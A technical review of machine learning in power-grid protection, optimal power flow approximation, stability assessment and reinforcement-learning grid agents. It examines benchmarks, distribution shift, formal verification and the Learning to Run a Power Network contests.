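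A model trained on the older grid could fail in the same way. A reading of 1,300 amperes used to mean a heavy load and may now mean a fault, which is a concept shift. The new pattern is also harder to predict. Phung, Le and Nguyen explain in *Understanding the Limits of Snapshot-Based Fault Diagnosis in Distribution Networks* (2026) that an inverter's response to a fault depends on its control settings rather than its physical properties, and that some inverters stop supplying current altogether during a disturbance. Two solar farms that differ only in their control settings can therefore produce different fault data.

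These changes are the main argument for machine learning in relays, since a model can combine many features of a waveform, while a simple relay uses one or two. PSRC was skeptical of replacing proven methods. It is unclear why a model should do better than a relay that fails if both use the same measurements, and engineers have little basis for trusting a model that uses patterns with no visible connection to the physics.

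### The EvEMTBench benchmark

Studies of machine learning in relays have been hard to compare because they used different grids, measurements and scores. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, September 2026) provides a common set of tests, using simulated voltage and current waveforms from four test grids that range from a 20-kilovolt European distribution network to a 345-kilovolt model of New England. Its 24 scored tasks include detecting a fault, identifying its type, locating it along the line and recognizing other events such as routine switching.

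The models receive 50-millisecond windows of waveform, with a new window starting every 5 milliseconds. The researchers compared four neural networks with a random forest, which used summary statistics such as the average and peak of each waveform. As simple baselines, they included a constant guess and, for fault detection, a fixed current threshold.

The models were trained on faults under varied operating conditions and tested first on held-out faults of the same kind. They were then tested on a separate, shifted set, which was not used to train or choose a model. It had the same network layout but a single operating state, and its fault conditions came from a preset list.

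On a grid with two parallel lines, with measurements from both ends of the faulted line, the model's average error in locating faults fell from 16.1% of the line's length on the ordinary test to 5.2% on the shifted one. Oelhaf and colleagues reject the lower error as evidence of robustness because the shifted faults occurred at only five positions along the line, under one operating state, so the two tests posed different problems. A constant guess would have had an error of about 31% on the shifted set, so the model did locate those faults, but this provides little evidence about other positions and operating states. On the 20-kilovolt grid, with measurements from one end only, the error rose from 23.9% to 30.5%. Both errors were close to that of a constant guess.

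The main score for detection was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of fault windows and the share of fault-free windows that the model classifies correctly. A model that always reports a fault scores 0.5. Under the shift, neural networks scored about 0.99 in several settings, including every setting on a 110-kilovolt grid. Scores on the ordinary test were between 0.83 and 0.95, so the shifted cases may have been easier here too.

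The random forest did much worse. The researchers used validation data from the ordinary set to choose the best trained model for each setting, and they chose the random forest in eight of the 12 detection settings. On the shifted set, its score fell to about 0.50 in several of these settings because it reported a fault in almost every window. A relay that did this would disconnect a healthy line as soon as it went into service. On the two-line grid, with measurements from one end, the random forest scored 0.499 and the simple current threshold scored 0.916. The random forest relied on the size of the currents and voltages, which change with the operating state, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the failure.

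The ordinary test had thus favored a model that failed when conditions changed. The false-alarm figures are also incomplete, because all the fault-free windows came from just before or after a fault. The detection task included no routine switching, so even a score of 0.99 does not show that a model would not mistake switching for a fault.

Models also transferred unevenly between grids. Neural networks trained on other simulated grids usually detected faults on a grid they had not seen with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 to 0.98. With measurements from one end of the line, they located faults on that grid no better than a constant guess. Training first on other grids brought no consistent benefit once data from the new grid were available.

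### Different errors behind similar scores

Models that score almost the same on one measure can differ widely in dependability. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line, from the public dataset *PROTECT-90* (2026). All three scored above 0.999 on a common measure, the probability that a model rates a random fault window as more likely to contain a fault than a random fault-free one. The researchers then set each model's trip threshold to limit false trips to a fixed share of fault-free windows.

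| | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault windows missed by boosted decision trees | 0.007% | 0.195% | 1.575% |
| Fault windows missed by the neural network | 0.008% | 0.039% | 3.128% |
| Fault windows missed by logistic regression | 1.99% | 16.13% | 45.87% |
| Episodes with a false trip after the fault cleared | 11.3–16.8% | 1.6–2.2% | 0.2–0.3% |

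At the loosest limit, logistic regression missed about 280 times as many fault windows as the decision trees, although the two models' overall scores were nearly identical. The table also shows that reducing false trips a hundredfold made the decision trees miss more than 200 times as many fault windows.

A model that misses a fault in one window can still detect it in the next, which comes 2.5 milliseconds later. At the loosest limit, the decision trees and the neural network detected every fault within 40 milliseconds, not counting delays in measurement, communication and the breaker. However, having many windows reduces security because each one is another chance for a false trip. With a false-trip rate of about 0.14% per window and hundreds of overlapping windows in each one-second episode, the decision trees tripped falsely at least once in 11.3% of episodes. Most false trips followed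 the end of a fault, probably because the waveform was still settling. Requiring several windows to indicate a fault before tripping might prevent many of them, but would add some delay.

False trips before a fault were much rarer, at 0.011% of episodes for the decision trees, or about one in 9,000. But this rate is weak evidence about years of service, because the episodes total only two and a half hours. By the rule of three, showing that a relay trips falsely less than once a year takes about three years of operation without a false trip, or the same total time across several relays.

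Moving a model to another relay can also change the kinds of errors it makes while its overall score stays nearly the same. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network at each of eight relays on a simulated 110-kilovolt grid and tested it at the other seven. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.730 at the training relay and 0.734 at the others. But the false-positive rate rose from 8.8% to 34.1%, while the share of missed fault windows fell from 39.9% to 31.8%. Models trained at the middle of the network's three substations gave false alarms in 67% of fault-free windows at the outer two.

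The network was deliberately simple and had to detect a fault anywhere on the grid from one relay's measurements, so these rates do not carry over to other designs. The result is still a good reason to test a model at each location and count missed faults and false alarms separately.

### Diagnosis from a single snapshot

After a relay clears a fault, the utility still has to find out what happened. Phung and colleagues studied a first step for local distribution networks, in which a model identifies the type of fault using only the voltages at a few points at one instant. The fault may connect one wire to the ground, two wires to each other, or all three wires together. The researchers simulated about 9,000 faults on each of three standard test networks.

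With error-free measurements from every available point, the type of almost every fault was clear. With three well-placed sensors of a common accuracy class, the model classified 90% to 96% of faults correctly, depending on the network. High-precision sensors raised this to between 96% and 99%. The common class allows an error above 1% in one measurement out of 100. Many studies treat 1% as the standard deviation of the error instead, which simulates a sensor that exceeds the limit 56% of the time. That mistake lowered the measured accuracy by one to five percentage points.

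Most of the errors involved faults with high electrical resistance, such as a wire touching a tree or dry ground. For these, the voltage drop at a sensor is roughly

drop ≈ κ / R

where R is the fault's resistance and κ depends on the locations of the fault and the sensor. At ten times the resistance, the drop is only a tenth as large, and eventually it is no larger than the sensor's error. On the smallest network, accuracy was 98% to 100% for faults below 1 ohm but only 66% between 32 and 100 ohms. The best models all performed about equally well, so a utility would gain more from better sensors than from a better model. High-resistance faults matter especially in places like California, because they can start fires while drawing too little current to trip an ordinary relay.

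The researchers also tested the effect of adding solar and other local generation. They used a public dataset of 12,600 simulated faults on a 240-node network in Iowa, with six levels of local generation, including none, and measured voltages at 93 points. They trained a model only on the cases with none and tested it on the other five levels.

| Inputs to the model | Trained on all six levels | Trained without local generation, tested with it |
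|---|---|---|
| Overall voltage statistics | 87.3% | 81–84% |
| Measures of imbalance between the three wires, plus voltage statistics | 91.3% | 89–90% |
| All voltages and their timing | 88.4% | 86–87% |

The imbalance measures held up best, probably because a fault on one or two wires unbalances the network whatever generators are connected. However, the simulations describe steady conditions and leave out the first moments of a fault, when inverter controls are still reacting. They therefore provide little evidence about relays, which have to act in those moments. In separate tests on the three standard networks, losing one of the three sensors reduced accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, so a broken sensor may do more harm than unfamiliar generation.

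The model can also be set to give no answer when its estimated probability for the most likely fault type is below a cutoff. Phung and colleagues found that setting aside the least certain 4% to 16% of cases, depending on the network, raised accuracy on the rest to 99%. High-resistance faults made up about half of the least certain tenth of cases, compared with a fifth of all cases. The test faults came from the same simulations as the training data. Under a distribution shift, a model may assign a high probability to the wrong fault type, so a utility would have to check the cutoff again after any large change to its network.

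An engineer can investigate the cases that the model sets aside. But a relay has to either trip or not, so a model inside a relay would need a conventional method to fall back on for those cases.

### Simulated faults and real recordings

The time, type and position of a simulated fault are known exactly, and simulated faults are good for exposing a model's weaknesses. The random forest's failure in EvEMTBench is a strong reason not to install that model, even though every waveform was artificial. Success in simulation is weaker evidence in favor of installing a model, because the simulator may differ from the real grid. The EvEMTBench and PROTECT-90 tests left out, among other things, sensors that distort large currents, and PSRC notes that real faults often look different from simulated ones.

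Most studies have not yet tested their methods on real faults. In *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) examined 119 studies and found high accuracy on simulated data but little validation under real conditions. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) reports that only 16.0% of the studies used real data and 1.7% released their code or models.

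Real faults are rare on any one line. PSRC cites figures from the State Grid Corporation of China, which had about 2,000 faults a year on 620,000 kilometers of high-voltage line, or one for every 310 kilometers. At that rate, a 100-kilometer line would have a fault about once every three years. Even across the whole network, it would take 15 years to record the 30,000 faults required to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000.

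There are more recordings of disturbances than labels for them. RTE, the French transmission operator, has released 12,053 recordings from its 90-kilovolt network without saying which were faults. In *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026) applied a detector with fixed rules and no trained model to these recordings, then reviewed 300 of them by hand. The detector had a recall of 96.6% and a precision of 79.2%, and it raised an alarm on 24% of the recordings without a fault. Most of the false alarms came from switching and other brief disturbances that resembled faults. The EvEMTBench detection task leaves out such disturbances.

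These figures are approximate. The researchers selected the 300 recordings partly based on the detector's output, and the reviewers could see its estimate while judging each one. They hope to use the detector's output as labels for training models, but a model trained this way could learn the detector's mistakes.

Some field data have labels, but the labels mark partial discharge, small sparks in damaged insulation that may come before a fault. *Frequency-based Multi Task learning With Attention Mechanism for Fault Detection* (2020) used 8,712 voltage signals labeled this way, from more than 20 sites. Researchers cannot use these labels to check whether a relay would trip correctly.

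### Trials in the field

PSRC listed only two existing applications in 2023. One is a neural network that helps determine when a relay should reconnect a line. After the relay disconnects one of the line's three wires, the two live wires may keep an arc burning, and reconnecting too early would restart the fault. The other application is software that helps engineers choose relay settings. The committee classed using neural networks to detect high-resistance faults as an emerging application. Sandia has tested a simulation-trained relay on a microgrid, a small network that can run independently.

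The committee recommends using machine learning to complement existing relays, and testing any such method on field data before it controls a breaker. Engineers can create real faults deliberately, but this is expensive and can damage equipment, and many utilities are giving it up. A cheaper option is monitoring mode, in which the new method records what it would have done while the existing relay stays in control.

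Monitoring mode tests security much faster than dependability. Suppose a utility runs a new detector for a year on 100 lines, each 100 kilometers long, and sees no errors. By the rule of three, the detector would falsely trip each line less than about once in 33 years, if later years resemble the trial. But at the Chinese fault rate, those lines would have only about 32 faults in the year, so the detector could still miss about one fault in 11.

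## Fast approximations of dispatch and stability calculations

Machine learning can also speed up calculations that operators already make from known physical equations, such as optimal power flow and simulations of whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. Researchers solve thousands of cases with conventional software, then train a model on the results so that it can estimate the answer to a new case almost instantly. Because the equations are known, a program can check a proposed dispatch (a set of generator outputs) before anyone uses it, which isn't possible with a demand forecast. When people raise concerns about these models' errors, supporters often reply that a physical check will catch them.

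### The optimal power flow problem

Operators often solve a simplified version called DC optimal power flow, which ignores losses and assumes the same voltage level everywhere. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. At bus i, let gᵢ be generation, cᵢ its cost per megawatt, dᵢ demand, and θᵢ the voltage angle, which measures the timing of the voltage. The problem is to choose the generation and the angles that

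minimize Σᵢ cᵢ gᵢ

subject to

gᵢ − dᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ) at every bus

gᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ gᵢ ≤ gᵢᵐᵃˣ for every generator

−Fᵢⱼ ≤ Bᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ) ≤ Fᵢⱼ for every line

The first expression is the total cost. The second is the power balance, which requires any power a bus generates beyond its own demand to flow out through its lines. The flow on a line is Bᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ), where Bᵢⱼ depends on the line's electrical properties. Fᵢⱼ is the most the line may carry.

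The full version, AC optimal power flow, adds losses, voltage limits and reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work. Its equations are nonlinear, so a solver needs many steps to approach the answer and starts again for each new set of demands. A trained neural network needs only a fixed series of simple operations. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) found that networks predicting every voltage on the grid were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver. Networks that predicted just the generator settings were only 40 to 140 times as fast, because they needed a power flow calculation afterward. Power flow calculates the voltages and line flows that result from given generator settings. It takes much less time than optimal power flow because it does not look for the cheapest settings.

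A neural network's answer can break physical limits because the cheapest dispatch usually lies at some of them. Cheap generators run at full output, and congested lines carry all they can. If the correct answer loads a line to exactly its limit of 500 megawatts, and the network's errors are as often high as low, about half its answers will overload the line. The predicted outputs also rarely add up to demand, so one generator has to cover the difference. In tests on DC problems, *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) found the worst generator violation at this balancing generator in 18 of 35 evaluations.

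A dispatch can be nearly optimal in cost and still be unusable, because shifting output between two plants with similar costs hardly changes the total cost but may overload a line. In *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), linear regression on a 300-bus DC problem came within 0.003% of the optimal cost on average, but its generator outputs were off by 2.4% and its answers violated the limits.

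### ML-OPF-Bench and its two load shifts

Liu and colleagues compared 11 methods for the DC problem and 12 for the AC problem on standard test grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses. Some methods only fit the solved examples, including linear regression, an ordinary neural network and a graph network, which uses the connections between buses. During training, others also add penalties for breaking physical limits. Hybrid methods correct or recompute the model's answer. Each grid had 10,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

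They then tested the models trained on the 118-bus grid under two shifts, without retraining. The milder shift raised the standard deviation of random demand variation from 12% to 25%, and errors, violations and cost gaps typically doubled or tripled. The harder shift used a heavily loaded, congested version of the grid with different operating limits. The ordinary neural network's prediction error rose from 0.711% to 78.020% in the DC problem and from 0.306% to 87.063% in the AC problem. With the graph network's answers, the AC power flow did not converge for any sample, meaning the program found no voltages consistent with the proposed settings.

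The harder test combines a covariate shift from heavier demand with a concept shift from the new limits. The limits cause a concept shift because the trained models do not receive them as inputs, and the same demand now has a different best dispatch. The 78% error therefore reflects the new limits as well as the unfamiliar demand. The methods trained with physical penalties had violations about as large as the ordinary network's, because the penalties described the old limits.

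Only two methods kept violations low. The first, for the DC problem, moves the predicted dispatch ĝ to the nearest one that satisfies the constraints:

minimize Σᵢ (gᵢ − ĝᵢ)² subject to the power balance and the limits

The DC constraints are linear, so a solver can do this quickly. The second method, for the AC problem, runs a power flow with the predicted settings, checks the result against the limits, and calls a conventional solver if it finds a violation. The table compares the time per case on the ordinary test for the same predictor with and without correction.

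| Correction | Grid | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest allowed dispatch (DC) | 118 buses | 0.45 ms | 4.5 ms |
| Nearest allowed dispatch (DC) | 300 buses | 0.48 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Check, then conventional solver (AC) | 118 buses | 11.3 ms | 564 ms |
| Check, then conventional solver (AC) | 300 buses | 17.9 ms | 1,553 ms |

Both corrections used the new limits, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge gave them an advantage unrelated to how well the underlying network generalized. The AC method also called its solver on every ordinary test case, so its good results came mostly from the solver, and the network probably saved little time. On the 300-bus grid, the solver failed to recover a valid answer in 108 of 1,000 cases, even without a shift. The DC correction can produce a dispatch that satisfies the simplified equations but breaks voltage limits on the real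 grid.

### How random load samples flatter a model

Most researchers create training and test cases by varying demand at random, in a way that can make a model look more robust than it is. In *On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow*, Popli, Davoodi and colleagues reviewed 16 published studies and listed five things that change on a real grid: the level and distribution of demand, its ratio of real to reactive power, the generators in service, the lines in service, and generation costs. Most of the studies varied only one.

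The researchers measured the effect on a modified, 60-bus version of Nordic32, a model of the Swedish transmission network. They solved about 10,000 cases for each of nine sets of assumptions. Each solution also had to satisfy the N-1 rule by keeping the grid within its limits after any of 52 single losses of a line or generator.

In the simplest dataset, all 22 loads rose and fell together. A neural network trained and tested on it predicted the power imported from Norway with an average error of 1.47 megawatts, the best test score of any network. It was also the least robust, with an error of about 90 megawatts when the loads also varied independently. A network trained on the more varied loads did well on both kinds of data.

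Other changes reduced accuracy more. Popli and colleagues scored each of 23 real-power outputs by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and below zero when a model does worse than always guessing the average. After they raised the costs of gas-fired generation and imports two- to threefold, only 13 outputs scored above zero. Taking a 175-megavolt-ampere line near the main north–south corridor out of service left 10 outputs above zero, but the outage of a line with the same rating in the far north left all 23 above zero. A line's rating is therefore a poor guide to which outages a training set needs to include.

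Some newer benchmarks separate these effects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models that approximate power flow when the network layout changes, when the load distribution changes, and when both change together. *LUMINA* (2026) includes a task in which the test grid is missing from the training data. In *Loop-OPF* (2026), competing models receive the new layout when a line or generator fails, so they at least have the information needed to adjust.

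### Formal verification

However well chosen, a test set contains a limited number of cases and may miss the worst one. Formal verification instead bounds a network's violation over every input in a stated region D:

worst violation = max over d in D of the largest amount by which the network's answer for demand d breaks a limit

Venzke and colleagues were the first to calculate this for DC optimal power flow. Each unit in their networks output max(0, z), so it was either off, with output zero, or on, with output z. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, so an optimization program can represent each unit's state with a yes-or-no variable and search for the demand that causes the largest violation. The table shows the results for line overloads, averaged over five networks per grid. In the search, each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

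| Grid | Largest overload in 100,000 samples | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 37.2 MW | 120.0 MW |
| 57 buses | 0.0 MW | 0.0 MW |
| 118 buses | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the true worst case was 32.7 times the worst in the samples. On the 57-bus grid, the calculation proved that no demand in the region could cause an overload. The worst cases lay at the edges of the region. In the three grids that Venzke and colleagues examined, trimming 8 percentage points from each end of the load range cut every worst case by more than 80%. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider range of demand than it will meet in use.

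The exact method becomes slow as networks grow. In a related calculation of how far a prediction could be from the optimal dispatch, the program did not finish within three hours on the 162- and 300-bus grids. Newer tools start from a looser bound and tighten it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how a leading tool does this. Suppose a unit's input z can lie anywhere from −1 to 3. Its output never rises above the straight line 0.75 × (z + 1), and straight lines are easy to carry through the later layers. The line can overestimate the output, however. At z = 0 it allows 0.75, but the true output is 0. If the final bound is still within the limits, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool divides the input region into smaller boxes, where the lines fit more closely, and repeats the calculation on each.

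With this tool, Giraud and colleagues bounded the violations of AC networks on grids of up to 793 buses. Penalizing the bound during training lowered the proven limit on voltage violations on the largest grid from 53 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Even 0.05 would be a serious violation, and the researchers accept that 0.35 may be too high for wide use. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that line overloads could not occur.

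Such a proof covers only its stated region. Giraud and colleagues allowed loads between 60% and 100% of nominal on a fixed network, so their bounds do not apply to a day of record demand or to the grid after a line outage. The region also includes load combinations that hardly ever occur, such as one town at its peak while its neighbor is at its minimum, and a large bound may reflect one of these.

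The verified limits also leave out the power balance at individual loads. On the 793-bus grid, the voltages predicted by the network trained with the penalty implied demand that was off by about 15% at the average load, compared with about 10% for the network trained without it. Proof that a predicted state respects the line limits is less useful if that state does not supply customers with the power they need.

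Scale is still a problem. Models of large real grids can have tens of thousands of buses, and Giraud and colleagues had to stop many calculations at a time limit before the bounds had settled. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. In the competition, which alpha-beta-CROWN won, they also had to tighten the rules for results so close to a limit that rounding could decide them, although rounding matters little compared with the violations in these grid studies.

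### Correction with a power flow in the loop

Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, tested a remedy that takes less computation than calling a full solver. Their program runs a power flow with the predicted settings and adds up the violations. It then calculates how each setting affects the total, adjusts the settings to reduce it and tries again, up to 40 times.

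They applied it to three existing models on a 14-bus grid. DeepOPF predicts some of the settings and reconstructs the rest, PINN includes the physical equations in its training, and FSNet searches for allowed answers each time it is used. All three were trained on loads within 10% of normal. The table shows the share of 1,000 cases in each condition that satisfied every limit.

| Condition | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet | Each model after correction |
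|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Demand shifted between areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 100% |

Training on the physical equations did not protect PINN, just as penalties did not protect the models in ML-OPF-Bench. Enforcing the limits at the time of use did help in both studies. Adding stressed cases to the training data is less dependable. In an earlier benchmark, Afrin and Ardakanian found that it did not consistently restore valid answers.

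The correction raised DeepOPF's average time from 33 to 70 milliseconds, still well below a conventional solver's 220 milliseconds. The correction ignores cost while it searches, but the corrected dispatches were on average only 1% to 10% more expensive than the best answer the solver found from five starting points. The solver's answer from a single starting point was 13% more expensive than that best answer, so ignoring cost did little harm here.

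However, a 14-bus grid is tiny, and a conventional solver already handles it in a fifth of a second. The method is not guaranteed to find a valid answer within 40 attempts. The failures of the full solver in ML-OPF-Bench suggest that valid answers are harder to recover on larger grids.

### Learned stability assessment

A dispatch can satisfy every limit and still leave the grid vulnerable to a disturbance. After a fault, generators speed up or slow down relative to one another, and if they drift too far apart they lose step and disconnect. To check for this, software computes the angle and speed of each generator in small time steps over the seconds after the fault. The calculation is slow, so operators simulate only the disturbances they consider most credible.

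In *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation*, Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer (2025) trained a neural network to predict these movements on a 9-bus grid. The network was more than 300 times as fast as the simulation, not counting training. They then tested it on two kinds of unfamiliar disturbance.

For changes in generator power, the network was trained on changes of up to 50% in either direction and tested on reductions of 50% to 70%. The largest error in generator angle grew about fivefold, but the predicted movements still roughly matched the simulation. The line-outage model, which had been the most accurate of all on the ordinary test, was trained on the loss of any one of four lines and tested on the loss of two others. Its largest error grew several hundredfold.

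The difference makes sense because a power reduction of 55% resembles one of 50%, but there are no gradual steps between losing one line and losing another. Retraining with 100 examples of the new outages reduced those errors about a hundredfold. But an operator would have to know in advance which outages to include, which may be feasible for single losses but not for every pair of losses on a large network. Arowolo and colleagues also simulated only cases where the grid stayed stable, so their results do not show whether the model would detect instability.

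A statistical test can address a broader question: has the share of unstable cases risen above an acceptable level under new conditions? Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, train a network to compress each operating condition and fault into a few numbers. Let R₀ be the distribution of these numbers for stable cases, R₁ the distribution for unstable ones, and p the share of unstable cases. The numbers for a new set of conditions should then follow the mixture

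Q = (1 − p) · R₀ + p · R₁

The test compares the observed Q with the mixtures that an acceptable p would produce, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. It needs no new simulations.

On a 39-bus grid with an acceptable share of 5%, the test gave a false alarm in 10% of trials with no unstable cases, the rate it was designed to allow. When 20% of cases were unstable, it missed the change in 1% of trials. An ordinary classifier used for the same purpose raised a false alarm every time.

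The method assumes that R₀ and R₁ do not change, which is close to the definition of label shift. The researchers created the new conditions on the 39-bus grid by mixing stable and unstable cases from the same dataset in different proportions, so the assumption held automatically. Stable cases may look different after a line outage or the addition of many inverters, so these error rates are weak evidence of how the test would perform then. Zheng and colleagues consider it better to simulate the new cases and count the unstable ones when there is time.

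### Does a physical check make the errors harmless?

The case for relying on physical checks is strong for dispatch. In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) argues that models with built-in repair steps can be "trustworthy by design" because they return only answers that satisfy the constraints and can guarantee the quality of those answers. If a check covers every relevant limit and uses an accurate grid model and a reliable solver, a bad prediction wastes some computing time but doesn't harm the grid. The check need not depend on the neural network's training data, so it also works under distribution shift.

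Under the N-1 rule, the program has to repeat the check for the loss of each component. On the 118-bus grid in ML-OPF-Bench, one prediction and power flow took about 11 milliseconds, so checking the loss of each of the 186 lines one after another would take about two seconds. Several computers can share this work, but the neural network's speed no longer determines how long the whole calculation takes.

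The time saved also depends on how often the check fails:

average time = prediction and check + q × solver

where q is the share of answers that need the solver. With the AC times for the same grid, about 11 milliseconds for the prediction and check and 553 for the solver, a q of 2% gives an average of 22 milliseconds. If every answer fails, the average is 564, slightly longer than using the solver alone. In Afrin and Ardakanian's tests, the share of DeepOPF's answers that broke a limit went from none under familiar conditions to all of them in extreme weather. An operator with a deadline would therefore still need enough computing power to run the solver on every case, and would need it most during a storm.

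A dispatch can also pass the check and be needlessly expensive, because the limits don't cover cost. Customers would pay the difference every hour without any alarm. Comparing a sample of the network's answers with full solutions would reveal the excess, as would comparing the dispatch's cost with a calculated lower bound on the minimum cost.

Errors in the grid model are harder to catch. If the grid model lists a disconnected line as in service, the check will calculate a flow on that line and underestimate the flow on neighboring lines. The check will also miss a demand forecast that is too low, as during Winter Storm Elliott, because it confirms only that the dispatch suits the forecast. A conventional solver would make the same mistakes, so they are not an argument against machine learning specifically. But when the training data, the check and the solver are all based on the same grid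 model, their agreement is not independent evidence that the dispatch is safe.

Checking a model's output before using it is mostly impractical for stability assessment. Checking a dispatch takes much less work than finding the best one, but the only full check on a prediction that the grid will stay stable is the slow simulation that the model was supposed to replace. An operator can remove false alarms by simulating every case the model marks as unstable, but this doesn't catch the unstable cases it marks as stable. The operator can also simulate a random sample of the cases marked stable. If none of them proves unstable, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of misses, as long as conditions stay the same.

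## Learning agents and language models that advise grid operators

An optimal power flow model gives an answer for one moment, but an operator facing an overloaded line may need a series of actions, each of which changes the options for the next. Reinforcement learning trains a model, called an agent, to choose such a series by trial and error. An agent can't practice on a live grid, so it has to learn in simulation, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE started Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions for such agents.

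### How an agent learns

At each step, the agent observes the state of the grid, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy sets the probability of each action in each state. The goal, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, is a policy that maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many agents estimate a value V for each state, which is the total reward they can expect from then on, and correct it after every step:

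new V(state) = old V(state) + α × [reward + γ × V(next state) − old V(state)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an agent earns one point for every five minutes without a blackout and values a certain state at 500 points. If a blackout follows immediately, the bracketed term is about −500 and the state's value falls. States that often lead to that one then lose value too, so over many simulated weeks the agent can learn to act well before a blackout would occur to avoid it.

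### The simulated grid and its rules

RTE's simulation software, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps and gives the agent every line flow, generator output and load. The agent can change the network's layout or the output of generators. In a substation, lines and other equipment connect to metal bars called busbars. If the agent moves some of the lines to a second busbar, the substation splits into two separate points and power takes different routes. Changing the layout this way costs almost nothing, whereas changing generators' output requires paying producers.

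In the second contest of 2020, agents could choose from more than 70,000 layout changes at each step, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). Two changes in a row give nearly 5 billion combinations.

A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, and its power moves to other lines. The agent can normally rearrange only one substation per step and must wait before changing it again. The game ends when any substation's customers lose supply, which the organizers call a blackout even if it is local.

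Van der Sar and colleagues note that the game's basic rules require the agent only to keep the existing network within its limits, while real operators must also satisfy the N-1 rule. An agent could therefore survive a week by running the grid in states that real operators would not allow.

### The contests and their winners

The contests became harder over time, as the survey by van der Sar and colleagues describes.

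| Contest | What was new | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A 14-bus grid with layout changes only | Two winners, both using neural networks |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations and planned maintenance | A graph neural network, with a fixed rule for reconnecting lines |
| Second contest of 2020 | Unexpected line losses, unfamiliar generation mixes and changes in generation | A neural network whose proposals the agent tested in simulation |
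| 2021 | Alarms to an operator | Learned predictions of line flows, a search up to four actions ahead, and simulation |
| 2022 | Batteries, 40% wind and solar power, and less than 3% fossil fuel | A search over future actions, with a separate optimizer for generation |

The 2023 contest repeated the 2022 design. The survey and TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023) name different winners for it.

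The second contest of 2020 had two tracks, each with 24 test weeks. The robustness track used the 36-substation grid, where an automatic opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The adaptability track used a 118-bus grid, where agents trained on generation mixes with 10% to 30% renewables and then faced mixes they had not seen. An agent from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with scores of 59.26 and 51.06 out of 100.

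Baidu's team first cut the list of layout changes to 1,000. A neural network proposed the most promising ones, and the agent simulated their effects before choosing. The top ten teams in both tracks all used simulation this way because none fully trusted the learned model. They also added fixed rules, such as acting only when a line was near its limit.

It is uncertain how much learning contributed. The runner-up in the adaptability track used no learning. It simulated an ordered list of 200 layout changes and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. The second- and third-place agents in 2022 also used no learning, and the second-place team had tried reinforcement learning without improving its results. Learning seems to have mattered more against the opponent in 2020, where the best agent that didn't use learning scored 41.38, about 18 points behind Baidu.

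### How an average score hides blackouts

In 2020 an agent scored −100 for a week if a blackout happened immediately, 0 if it did no better than an agent that never acted, and 80 if it reached the end without a blackout. It could earn up to 20 more points by cutting costs, but no agent did. The final score was the average over the 24 weeks.

Very different records can produce the same average. An agent that completes 18 of the 24 weeks and scores 0 in the other six averages 60. An agent also averages 60 if the grid blacks out in all 24 weeks but runs long enough to score 60 in each.

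In the robustness track, every agent blacked out in nine of the 24 weeks, nearly all in winter, when demand was high. Baidu's score of 59.26 therefore includes at least nine blackouts. In the adaptability track, no agent completed seven of the weeks, all with at least 27% renewables. Marot and colleagues judged that two of the nine robustness weeks were nearly impossible with the allowed actions, and that three of the seven adaptability weeks began with too many overloads to fix. The other 11 weeks appeared feasible, so the agents' choices probably caused many of these blackouts.

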